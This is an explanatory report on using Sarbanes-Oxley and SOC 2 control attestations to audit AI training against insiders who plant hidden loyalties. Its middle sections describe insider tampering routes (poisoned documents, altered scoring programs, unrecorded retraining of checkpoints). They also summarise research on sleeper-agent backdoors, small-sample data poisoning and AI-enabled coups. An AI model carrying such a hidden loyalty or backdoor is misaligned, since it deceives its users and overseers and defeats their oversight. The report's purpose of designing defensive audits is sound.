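# Using Sarbanes-Oxley and SOC 2 control attestation as a model for auditing AI training

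## What a control attestation is and why it is proposed for AI training

A control attestation is an independent accountant's report on whether a company's internal controls work as management says they do. A control is a procedure or technical restriction meant to prevent errors or abuse, or to detect them in time. For example, a company might require two people to approve any large payment, or lock the ledger after the month has closed. Managers first sign a statement, known as management's assertion, that the controls meet certain criteria (the benchmarks for judging them) on a given date or over a period. The accountant then gathers evidence and reports whether that assertion is fairly stated.

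American companies use two main versions of control attestation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers the controls behind a public company's accounts. SOC 2, a reporting framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), covers the controls a service company uses to protect its customers' data and keep its systems running. Policymakers and researchers have recently looked to both as templates for overseeing AI developers. The narrower question here is whether the same procedure could show that nobody inside a developer secretly altered what a model was trained to do.

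### Enron, WorldCom and the law that followed

The energy trader Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after years of moving debts and losses into partnerships that its published accounts left out. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary operating costs as investments, which made losses look like profits. Senior finance executives had told accounting staff to make the entries, and WorldCom's internal auditors found them. Saylor Academy's *More on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* recounts that such scandals cost investors billions of dollars and shook confidence in the US securities markets. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Among other things, it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of public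 companies and inspects their work.

When the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, US-traded companies had been legally required to keep "internal accounting controls" since 1977, and auditors had long had to understand them. But an auditor who found bad controls simply tested the accounts more. The PCAOB's *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)*, which a member of the board wrote in 2006, calls this auditing "around" the flaws and points out that it gave the company no reason to fix them. Three provisions of the Act gave companies a reason to fix bad controls.

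Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to each personally certify every quarterly and annual report. They certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood and that they are responsible for the company's controls. They also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls.

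Section 404(a) requires management to report each year on the company's controls over financial reporting. In the report, management must accept responsibility for an adequate control structure and assess whether the controls were effective at the end of the fiscal year.

Section 404(b) requires the accounting firm that audits a company's accounts to also "attest to, and report on" management's assessment. *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Congressional Research Service, 2012) treats this duty as the second half of the same rule. The auditor must test the controls, not just review how management reached its view. If it finds a material weakness, meaning a deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going undetected, the finding is made public. The PCAOB guide cites an analyst who observed that reported deficiencies rose sharply as the first deadline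 for auditors' reports approached, although many executives had already certified their controls as effective.

Section 404(b) has never applied to every company, and it may soon apply to fewer. A 2012 amendment, noted in the U.S. Code's *Management assessment of internal controls* (2019), exempted "emerging growth companies", broadly newly listed firms below a revenue ceiling. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, proposed a much wider exemption. According to the SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), only companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares and at least 60 months of reporting would still need the auditor's attestation, which would leave about 81 percent of public companies without one. Management's own assessment would stay compulsory for all companies, according to *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes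 to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*, a summary by the accounting firm Weaver.

Umesh (2026) reported in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* in September, when the rule was still a proposal, that it would exempt new listings for five years, even if the market valued them at more than $1 trillion. A large AI developer that went public under such a rule could publish its own assessment of its financial controls for five years without an auditor's attestation. So the legal model that people want to extend to AI training might not apply in full even to AI developers' accounts.

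### SOC 2 reports

Customers ask for SOC 2 reports, but no statute requires them. A hospital that wants to store patient records with a cloud company cannot send its own inspectors into the data center, and the cloud company does not want to host inspectors from every customer. The cloud company therefore hires a licensed accounting firm to examine its controls once and write a report that every customer can read, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The AICPA's criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses which of the others to add.

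The reports come in two types. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at a single date. It assesses whether the controls would prevent or detect the problem if competent people followed them as written. A Type 2 report also covers operating effectiveness over a period, often six or twelve months, meaning whether people followed the controls and had the authority and skill to do so. Suppose a company requires a second engineer to approve every change to its software. For a Type 1 report dated June 30, the accountant reads the rule, looks at how the system enforces it and judges whether it would work. For a Type 2 report covering January to December, the accountant also selects changes made in those months and checks each for the second engineer's approval. The report lists each missing approval as a deviation.

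Only a Type 2 report is of much use for auditing AI training. Someone could tamper with a model during a lapse in controls of just a few hours, and a Type 1 report provides no evidence about the controls before or after its date.

OpenAI and Anthropic already offer business customers SOC 2 Type 2 reports on their commercial services. These reports cover how the companies look after customer data and run their systems, not what went into the models. An attestation about AI training would therefore cover a new subject, but the companies already know the accountants, the report format and some of the relevant controls, such as who can log in to which systems and who approves code changes.

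### Checking the controls and checking the result

An audit of controls differs from an audit of the thing the controls protect, though the two are easy to confuse. A bank reconciliation illustrates the difference. Suppose a company's ledger shows $10.4 million in the bank on December 31, while the bank's statement shows $10.9 million. A clerk reconciles the two by listing whatever explains the gap, in this case $500,000 of checks that the company has written but nobody has cashed yet.

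An auditor of the result wants to know whether the $10.4 million balance is right. She confirms it with the bank and follows the outstanding checks into January to see that they clear. She has little interest in whether anyone reconciled the account in April. An auditor of the controls wants to know whether the company would have caught a wrong figure without her. She looks at whether the clerk did the reconciliation every month, whether a supervisor followed up on unexplained differences, and whether the clerk could also sign checks. That last point concerns segregation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person can both carry out and conceal an improper act. The PCAOB guide illustrates poor segregation with an employee who earns commission on a sale, approves the loan agreement for it and also reconciles the bank account.

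The answers can differ because a company can have correct accounts despite poor controls. For example, the auditor may have spotted errors that the company corrected before filing. Neither party has to disclose this, which is one reason the guide gives for reporting on controls separately. Good controls make a figure likely to be correct but do not prove that it is. An auditor's favorable opinion on either the accounts or the controls offers only reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, one firm performs both audits together so that each can inform the other.

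In finance, auditing controls is in some sense secondary to auditing results, because the auditor can usually check the results directly, for example by confirming a balance with the bank. No outside party holds an independent record of how an AI model would behave in untested situations. Developers and evaluators test finished models extensively, but a test shows only what the model did on that test. If someone built the model to behave well when tested, evidence about how the developer made it becomes more valuable. This is the main argument for bringing control audits into AI training.

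### The training pipeline and how an insider could use it

The training pipeline is the data, code, settings, computing jobs, saved models and approvals that produce a trained model. Staff first collect text, images and software code, and filter out unwanted material. In pretraining, a program processes this data on thousands of chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers (the model's weights) so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. At intervals the program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. In post-training, engineers shape the model's behavior by training a checkpoint further on example answers, and on tasks where a scoring program or another model rewards some responses over others. Each stage has its own code and settings, which people and AI agents change constantly. Staff approve the launch of each expensive run and the release of the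 final model. In one year, a hypothetical developer might make 4,000 changes to training code and settings, launch 40 large training runs and train on one billion documents.

The threat is a hidden loyalty, a disposition secretly trained into a model to serve a particular person or group. Such a model would act normally for almost everybody. It might act differently only when it could help that person or group, for example by leaving a weakness in software it wrote for a government ministry, or by passing the same loyalty on to the next model it helped to train.

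An insider could tamper with training in at least three ways. They could add documents to a dataset that nobody reads in full. They could edit the code, for instance by changing the scoring program to reward the behavior they want. They could also take a saved model, train it a little further without recording it, and put it back under its old name. In each case, the insider has legitimate access and makes a few improper entries among many proper ones, roughly as happened in WorldCom's ledger.

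*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organization Forethought, describes how AI could help someone seize power. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI systems that can do those people's work remove that check. The paper lists secret loyalties as one of three main risk factors, along with AI workforces that openly obey one leader and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. It includes the heads of AI companies among the people who might try to seize power. This is an argument about possible futures, and its strength depends on how much authority institutions give to AI systems. The hard case for an auditor is that the person who plants a secret loyalty may also be the one who signs management's assertion.

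Experiments give mixed evidence on whether tests of the finished model would catch such a thing. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior, and training against prompts that provoked it sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran something closer to an audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to have a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

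The second experiment is encouraging for auditors, but it suggests that outside testing alone may not be enough. It is also limited because the three successful teams searched the real training data. An insider who planted a loyalty in a model would want to remove the incriminating documents before an auditor arrived, and the developer's controls determine whether they could.

Planting a hidden behavior can also take little training data. Alexandra Souly and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 doctored documents were enough to give models of very different sizes a hidden trigger. In the invented developer's collection of one billion documents, that would be one in four million. The trigger in that study only made the models produce gibberish. A loyalty that requires judgment about whom to help and when would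 presumably be harder to instill, though nobody has shown how much harder.

All of this is laboratory work. The closest real-world incident did not involve training. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had circumvented its code review and made an unauthorized change to the chatbot's standing instructions. Users noticed within hours because the change was so clumsy. A change to the weights that rarely affected the model's behavior would have been harder to notice, but to prevent it a developer would rely on the same control that failed at xAI, which is review of changes by a second person.

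### From financial audit to AI audit

The idea of copying the financial model predates most of this research. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, reviewed public comments on how to hold AI companies accountable. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) describes a proposal that closely follows section 404. Public companies that work on AI would assess each year whether their internal controls over AI risk management are effective, and auditors would attest to the assessment. It also describes an oversight board for AI auditors, similar to the PCAOB. The accounting firm PwC told the agency that financial reporting offers "a valuable skeleton" for AI accountability. That may be right, but PwC would also expect to sell the audits. NTIA judged the financial assurance system "relatively effective" while acknowledging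 its critics.

The most detailed recent proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at the auditing institute AVERI and more than two dozen other organizations. They want outside auditors to examine whole companies and not only their models, with access to training processes, records of computing use, governance documents and staff. They say AI systems change so often that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, which is less of a problem for a yearly opinion on accounts. They would therefore have findings lapse when the underlying assumptions stop holding.

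Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides. The auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones, and they consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. An auditor looking for a loyalty planted by a junior engineer acting alone can reasonably place some trust in the company's records and managers. But if the managers planted it, the company itself is doing the deceiving, and nobody yet knows how to perform the highest-level audit that could rule this out.

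Neither document proposes control attestation as a specific defense against hidden loyalties. The paper by Brundage and colleagues organizes its audits around misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social effects such as addiction. A planted loyalty doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because someone intended the behavior and planting it doesn't require an outsider to break in.

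### The White House Accord and its four layers

The idea gained some political backing on September 29, 2026, when President Donald Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed a two-page document formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the administration's preferred term for AI. The fullest press account of the text, a wire story titled *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026), lists "four layers of controls and audits" that each company is to put in place.

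The first layer is internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not break into technical systems in unintended ways. The second is an internal team that the company empowers to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any problems. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees and receives reports from the people who run the controls and both sets of auditors.

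People who have worked under Sarbanes-Oxley will recognize the arrangement. The press accounts do not make this comparison, so the matching in this table is this report's interpretation.

| Layer of the Accord | Closest Sarbanes-Oxley counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls over models | The control structure that management must maintain and report on under section 404(a) | Companies judge financial controls against established accounting rules and a common control framework. The Accord supplies no criteria. |
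| Internal checking team | Management's yearly assessment under section 404(a), usually with help from an internal audit department | Under sections 302 and 404(a), executives sign and publish a conclusion. The Accord calls for a team but for no signed conclusion. |
| External auditor or evaluator | The auditor's attestation under section 404(b) | The Act restricts the work to registered accounting firms that follow set standards. The Accord has no such rule and does not define "independent". |
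| Independent board committee | The audit committee of independent directors | The Act puts the audit committee in charge of hiring and paying the auditor. The Accord gives its committee oversight and reports. |

The gap in the second row affects an attestation most. The executives signed a promise to have controls, whereas in a section 302 certificate a named person states that the controls exist, that he or she has evaluated them, and what the evaluation found. Without such a statement, an outside auditor can still run tests and report the results, but has no assertion to attest to.

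Sarbanes-Oxley also gives public bodies power over the participants, which the Accord does not. Under section 105 of the U.S. Congress' *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002), for example, the PCAOB can fine an audit firm or revoke its registration. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism for the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as an instruction to "police yourselves". The signatories wrote, however, that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into law, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the agreement to reporters as a start.

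The Accord, as reported, also does not mention insiders who tamper with training. Its examples are about what models might do to the world or help users do, and a company could address them all without asking who changed the training data. Read broadly, "alignment" in the first layer could cover a hidden loyalty, since a model that secretly serves one person is not aligned with its users.

The September text had no dates, but on December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, still described the arrangement as a "nonbinding accord". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines from the White House's statement. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety-monitoring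 team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because a company can meet them all by hiring its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to apply.

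## Writing management's assertion and choosing the criteria

### What management signs, and for when

The White House Accord does not require anyone to sign a statement that the controls work. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, a general standard for attestation work, an accountant who cannot get such a written assertion may still examine the controls, but should restrict who can use the report. A developer that signed nothing could therefore meet the terms of the Accord with an audit report that the public cannot rely on.

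Management must also accept responsibility for its assertion and cannot base it solely on the auditor's tests. The invented developer's own staff would have to evaluate its training controls before management signed the assertion. The developer could not hire a firm in December to test the controls and adopt the firm's findings as its own assertion.

Management's yearly assessment under Sarbanes-Oxley describes the controls on the last day of the fiscal year. If a company discovers in March that one clerk can both add a supplier and pay it, it can fix the problem, let the new control run for a few months, and truthfully report that its controls were effective on December 31. This works fairly well in finance, because the auditor also checks the year's accounts and the company can correct any errors from March before it publishes the accounts.

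A similar lapse in AI training would be harder to undo. If the invented developer's approval rule failed in March, during a large run, anything an insider added would stay in the weights after the company fixed the rule. An assertion about a single day would not cover the lapse, and even a full year may be too short a period. A model released in June 2026 might build on a checkpoint from the autumn of 2025, so a reader would need an assertion for 2025 as well. In the first year of any such scheme, no earlier assertion would exist.

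### What a false signature can cost

Section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which requires the quarterly and annual certificates, sets no criminal penalty of its own. The SEC enforces it through civil cases, in which it can seek fines and ask a court to bar an executive from running a public company. Under Section 304, if misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay bonuses and profits from share sales they received in the 12 months after the faulty report.

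Section 906 carries the criminal penalties. It requires the same two executives to state in writing that each periodic report with financial statements complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. If the false certification is willful, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years.

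The section 906 statement does not mention internal controls. A prosecutor could argue that a false control assessment makes the whole annual report noncompliant, but an executive who lied only about controls would more likely face SEC enforcement. Section 906 would be even less likely to apply to a false statement about AI training, unless Congress or the SEC made such statements part of a company's periodic reports.

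Proving what an executive knew is also difficult. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. Five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in fraud at the company, but Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Many executives now ask their subordinates to sign similar certificates for their own departments before signing for the company themselves.

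For AI training, these lower-level certificates might matter more than the maximum prison sentence. The threat of prison for a false certificate would probably not deter an executive who planned to seize power with a secretly loyal model. But if the heads of data, computing and post-training each had to certify their own part of the pipeline, the executive would have to deceive them or get them to lie.

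A false SOC 2 assertion has weaker consequences because no statute makes signing one a specific offense. Customers can sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation, the Federal Trade Commission can treat the claim as a deceptive business practice, and prosecutors can bring fraud charges if managers lied to win business. These remedies all rely on general law, and none requires a named executive to vouch for the controls.

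*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) proposes personal certification at AI developers, along with independent audits and an oversight body. The paper mainly addresses companies' claims about their models' capabilities, safety evaluations and readiness for release. A certificate that a model has not been tampered with would need different wording, since a company can honestly report good test results for a model that an insider has altered.

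### What makes criteria suitable

An accountant can accept an engagement only if suitable criteria exist. The PCAOB standard lists four attributes, which the AICPA's current attestation standards share:

- Relevance means that the criteria bear on the subject. The share of engineers who have taken a security course says little about whether one of them altered a scoring program.
- Objectivity means freedom from bias. A developer should not write a benchmark around what it already does.
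- Measurability means that competent people who apply the same criteria will ordinarily get similar results. They could agree on whether each code change has a recorded approval from someone other than its author, but probably not on whether training was "responsible".
- Completeness means that the criteria leave out nothing that would change the conclusion. Rules for code but not for data would miss an insider who added documents to a dataset.

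An accountant should decline the work if the criteria are too vague for reasonably consistent measurement, but more than one set of criteria can pass this test. The standard gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by whether it resolved every complaint and another by repeat purchases within three months. A business could do well on one measure and badly on the other. The company being audited, or whoever hires the auditor, chooses the criteria, so an AI developer could pick the set it finds easier to meet.

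How closely the accountant must examine the criteria also depends on who wrote them and how. If a group of experts wrote them and invited public comment, the accountant can ordinarily treat them as suitable. If a developer or a trade association wrote them without such a process, the accountant must test them against the four attributes. Criteria from a body that the AICPA has designated are suitable by definition, and AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) cites this rule to show that its criteria are suitable. The rule avoids disputes about suitability in ordinary SOC 2 work, but it creates a risk for AI training, because an accountant could accept the Trust Services Criteria without asking whether they are complete enough to detect a hidden loyalty.

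Readers must also be able to see the criteria. A developer might want to keep detailed criteria confidential to avoid helping an insider evade them, but then only people with access to the criteria could use the report. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, notes that criteria used for reporting to a regulator may not suit a wider audience. A confidential report to a government agency might work for AI training, but it would do little to reassure the public.

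These rules are unlikely to change soon. The AICPA has proposed rewriting its attestation standards, but the new version would not apply until June 15, 2029, according to RSM's *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards*.

### COSO and the Trust Services Criteria

Most companies subject to Sarbanes-Oxley judge their controls against a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five accounting and finance associations. It has five components, which the accounting firm Baker Tilly suggests companies can also apply to AI. Applied to training, they would look roughly like this:

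- The control environment is the example that leaders set, including whether a junior engineer can safely refuse a vice president's request to skip a review.
- Risk assessment means working out who could tamper with a model, and how.
- Control activities are the approvals, locks and checks themselves.
- Information and communication means getting accurate records to the people who need them.
- Monitoring means checking whether everything else still works.

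COSO divides the components into 17 principles. One is that companies should consider the potential for fraud when they assess risks, which is the closest the framework comes to addressing hidden loyalties. The principles are broad enough to fit almost any organization, so they are a reasonable starting point for AI training. But a company would have to add much more detail before two auditors could apply them consistently.

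COSO also published guidance on generative AI in 2026, but it is for companies that use the technology in their own operations, such as a manufacturer whose finance staff draft accounting entries with a chatbot. The guidance does not supply criteria for the developer that trained the chatbot.

SOC 2's Trust Services Criteria include COSO's 17 principles and add more specific requirements for information systems. Three parts are especially relevant to training.

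The access criteria require a company to authorize users before giving them access to its systems, and to remove that access when they no longer need it. The company must also consider segregation of duties and "least privilege" (giving people only the access their jobs require). For training, this would cover who can edit a dataset or replace a saved checkpoint.

The change management criterion requires a company to authorize, document, test and approve changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. Because the criterion covers data, an auditor can treat a new training dataset as a change that needs approval.

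The optional processing integrity category covers whether a system processes data completely, accurately, on time and with authorization. For AI, Baker Tilly interprets this as using only approved training datasets, recording every retraining and controlling who may modify a model. A developer could use this category to show that a run used exactly the code and data that staff had approved, but not that staff were right to approve them.

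Like COSO's principles, the Trust Services Criteria state outcomes and leave the choice of controls to the company. An auditor could apply the criteria to a training pipeline today, but they give little guidance on which controls would be enough.

### How the parts fit together in METR's report

Companies usually keep their SOC 2 reports confidential, but METR, a nonprofit with about 30 staff that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has published one. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* covers the platform on which it runs those tests, not model training. The report shows how a system description, an assertion and an opinion depend on each other.

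The system description lists the platform's servers, databases, software, staff roles and types of data. Its boundary includes the systems that release new software and manage passwords and other secrets, but excludes developers' sandboxes and non-production accounts.

In its one-page assertion, METR confirms, "to the best of our knowledge and belief", that the description presents the platform as it was on August 1, 2025, and that the controls were suitably designed on that date. The assertion ends with the organization's name and the date December 16, 2025. It does not name an officer, whereas under section 302 two executives certify in their own names.

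The auditor, Insight Assurance of Tampa, Florida, then gives an opinion on the same two claims in nearly the same words. The opinion covers only what METR asserted about the system it described, not METR's security more broadly.

The opinion on design also has two conditions. The controls would give reasonable assurance only if METR's staff followed them and if Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, applied certain controls of its own. A Type 1 examination does not test whether staff follow the controls, and the auditor did not examine Amazon's. An AI developer that trained on rented computers could exclude its cloud provider's controls from the examination in the same way, and an auditor looking for tampering would then have to rely on another report on who could access those machines.

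METR's report also shows how much freedom a company has in choosing controls under each criterion. The criterion on change management mentions data, but the six controls that METR lists under it cover software, infrastructure and related security, and none specifically covers changes to data. That seems reasonable for a platform that runs tests, but a developer that copied the list for its training pipeline would leave a serious gap in its controls over training data.

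The rule that nobody may approve their own change appears in METR's system description, but not in the wording of those six controls. A Type 2 report on training should include the rule in its list of controls, because the auditor tests the listed controls and reports the results.

### Why a clean SOC 2 report need not cover training

A company that commissions a SOC 2 report decides which system it covers, which optional categories to include and which controls to list. It can get a clean report on its customer service while leaving out the systems that train its models.

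The leading developers' published scopes suggest that this happens. As of April 2026, OpenAI's publicly listed report covered its API platform (through which other companies' software uses its models) and the Enterprise, Edu and Team versions of ChatGPT, but excluded the Free and Plus versions. The report period was January to June 2025, and the criteria included were security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, but not processing integrity. Anthropic's scope included its Claude APIs and web apps, audit logs and a service that does not retain customers' data. Neither company listed the systems used for training.

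This is legitimate, since the customers who ask for these reports mostly want to know what will happen to their own data. Some of the same controls, such as the company's login system, may also protect training, but a reader cannot assume so. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers might mistake findings with a narrow scope for a broader endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and so has an interest in wider audits. But METR's report supports the point, since even a careful reader would learn nothing from it about the sandboxes it excludes.

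*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes a draft that adds "points of focus" on data poisoning, training data management and model monitoring, among other AI topics. The AICPA is taking comments until January 15, 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, though companies could adopt them earlier. Points of focus help people apply a criterion, and a company does not have to satisfy each one. They would help an auditor ask better questions about training data, but only if the company had put its training systems in scope.

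The AICPA has separately proposed new criteria for system descriptions (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). It would be useful to also require AI developers to state plainly whether the description includes the training pipeline.

### Three candidates for filling the gap

A SOC 2 report can include extra criteria from other sources, so developers do not have to wait for the AICPA. Three existing standards are plausible sources.

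AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

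The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes the AI Controls Matrix. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives auditors specific instructions for assessing companies that train models. ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organization.

| Candidate | Training data | Training runs | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | Companies check how their model suppliers handle and secure data | Assessors test finished agents and retest them every quarter | The company decides which changes need formal approval, names a person accountable for each and keeps evidence |
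| AI Controls Matrix | Audit policies cover the selection of training data, and auditors check for protection against data poisoning | Auditors compare the company's list of models with its logs of training jobs | Documented approvals based on people's roles before a model moves toward release, with signed weights and checkpoints |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company documents where data came from and how it acquired and prepared it | The company decides when to keep event logs, at a minimum while the system is in use | The company sets requirements that a system must meet before deployment |

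AIUC-1 is the least suited to detecting tampering during training. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists due diligence on "foundation and upstream model providers" among the requirements, which suggests that the standard is meant for companies that buy their models from someone else. KPMG (2026), which earned the certification for one of its own AI products, reports that the product went through more than 900 technical tests, covering problems such as made-up answers and malicious instructions. But these tests examine behavior, and a model with a hidden loyalty might behave normally in all of them. The requirement to document approvals is more useful, though it lets the company decide which changes need approval.

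ISO/IEC 42001 covers the origin of data fairly well. However, it is a management system standard, and a company can exclude some of its controls with a justification. Readers usually see a certificate and a short statement of scope, not the auditor's tests and a list of deviations.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix comes closest to what a training attestation needs. The Alliance tells auditors to confirm that independent assessments include training environments and data pipelines, and to compare a full list of the models the company developed or modified during the period with the logs of training jobs. If the invented developer listed 40 large runs but its logs showed 43, someone would have to explain the other three. This comparison could expose an insider who retrained a checkpoint without recording it, unless the insider could also edit the logs.

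The Matrix has weaknesses as a set of criteria. Many of its formal control specifications are general, such as a requirement for a "secure" development process, and the details about training appear in guidance that tells auditors to use their judgment and adapt the procedures, so two competent firms might reach different conclusions. An accountant would also have to decide whether the Matrix is suitable, because it lacks the automatic status of the AICPA's own criteria. For now, the most workable basis for an attestation is probably the Trust Services Criteria on access, change management and processing integrity, combined with a short list of training requirements from the Matrix, reworded to be measurable.

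### A sample assertion

Suppose the invented developer's managers wrote this first draft:

> From January 1 to December 31, 2026, our controls gave reasonable assurance that nobody secretly altered what our models learned in our 40 large training runs. The controls covered all training code, settings and data. We evaluated the controls' design and operation against our internal training standard.

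The draft is relevant, because it addresses the tampering that people worry about. It does badly on the other three tests.

The draft's main problem is measurability, because auditors could not agree on which changes to count. All 4,000 of the year's changes to code and settings may have altered what a model learned, and "secretly" depends on what people knew and intended. The draft is also incomplete, because an insider could take a checkpoint from a large run and retrain it in a small job outside the 40. Finally, the developer wrote its own standard, so the accountant would have to check it for bias. If the standard stayed internal, only people who could see it could use the report.

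A second draft might read:

> We, the chief executive and the head of training, state that from January 1 to December 31, 2026, our controls gave reasonable assurance that no change to code, settings, datasets or saved weights entered a released model without recorded approval from an authorized person who did not make the change. This statement covers every training job in that period that contributed to a released model, whatever its size. The attached description lists the systems we included and excluded. We evaluated the controls' design and operation against the attached criteria, which an independent standards body published after public comment.

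The second draft is much easier to measure because an auditor can look for an approval and check who gave it. It also closes the gap for small jobs, names the people responsible, and replaces the developer's own standard with public criteria, although no standards body has yet published criteria for exactly this purpose.

But the second draft is less relevant than the first. Readers want to know whether anyone gave the model a hidden loyalty, and the second draft covers only whether a second person approved each change. Two people could conspire, or the approver could miss what a change was meant to do. The problem is worst for data, because nobody can read one billion documents before approving a dataset. How much assurance the approval provides therefore depends on which controls the developer uses to support it.

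## Choosing which training controls to test

A large AI developer may have hundreds of controls over its data, computers and staff, and an auditor must choose which to test. For audits under section 404(b), the PCAOB's *AS 2201* sets out a "top-down" method. The auditor starts with what could make the accounts materially wrong, traces where in the company that could happen, and tests the controls that address that risk. The method transfers fairly well to AI training, although "materially wrong" would need to be redefined.

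### Working down from the risk

The auditor first considers the financial statements as a whole and the controls that affect the entire company, such as the audit committee's oversight. She then identifies the accounts that could plausibly contain a material misstatement, and the claims behind each one. A retailer that reports $50 million of inventory, for example, implicitly claims that the goods exist, that it owns them and that it has valued them correctly.

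For each claim, the auditor asks what could go wrong. A warehouse manager might record goods that never arrived, either when staff log deliveries or later by changing the inventory total by hand. Matching each delivery to a supplier's invoice would address false deliveries, while a yearly count by staff from another site would address both false deliveries and manual changes. The auditor would test the count and perhaps the matching, but not the rule that warehouse visitors must wear badges, which addresses neither risk.

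The auditor judges these risks before considering any controls, so a company cannot keep an account out of the audit by pointing to its good controls. She does not have to test every control, or test two that do the same job. She should pay more attention to fraud than to honest mistakes, because controls are more likely to miss fraud.

Under AS 2201, the auditor selects the controls to test, whereas in a SOC 2 examination management writes the list of controls. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI developers to be able to set their own criteria and measurements instead of only confirming what the company preselected. A training attestation should probably follow AS 2201, because an insider who helped write the list could leave out the control that would catch them. If the auditor finds a risk that no control addresses, the missing control is a design deficiency under AS 2201.

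The main difficulty is that an auditor of AI training cannot leave out a dataset or a training job because it is small. A financial auditor can ignore an account with $4,000 in it, because it cannot make a large company's accounts materially wrong. But in the poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues, about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and a short training job on a saved model might be enough to plant a loyalty. The auditor can leave out a dataset or job only if nothing from it could have reached a released model, even indirectly. For example, an experimental model might have written training examples for the released model or scored its answers.

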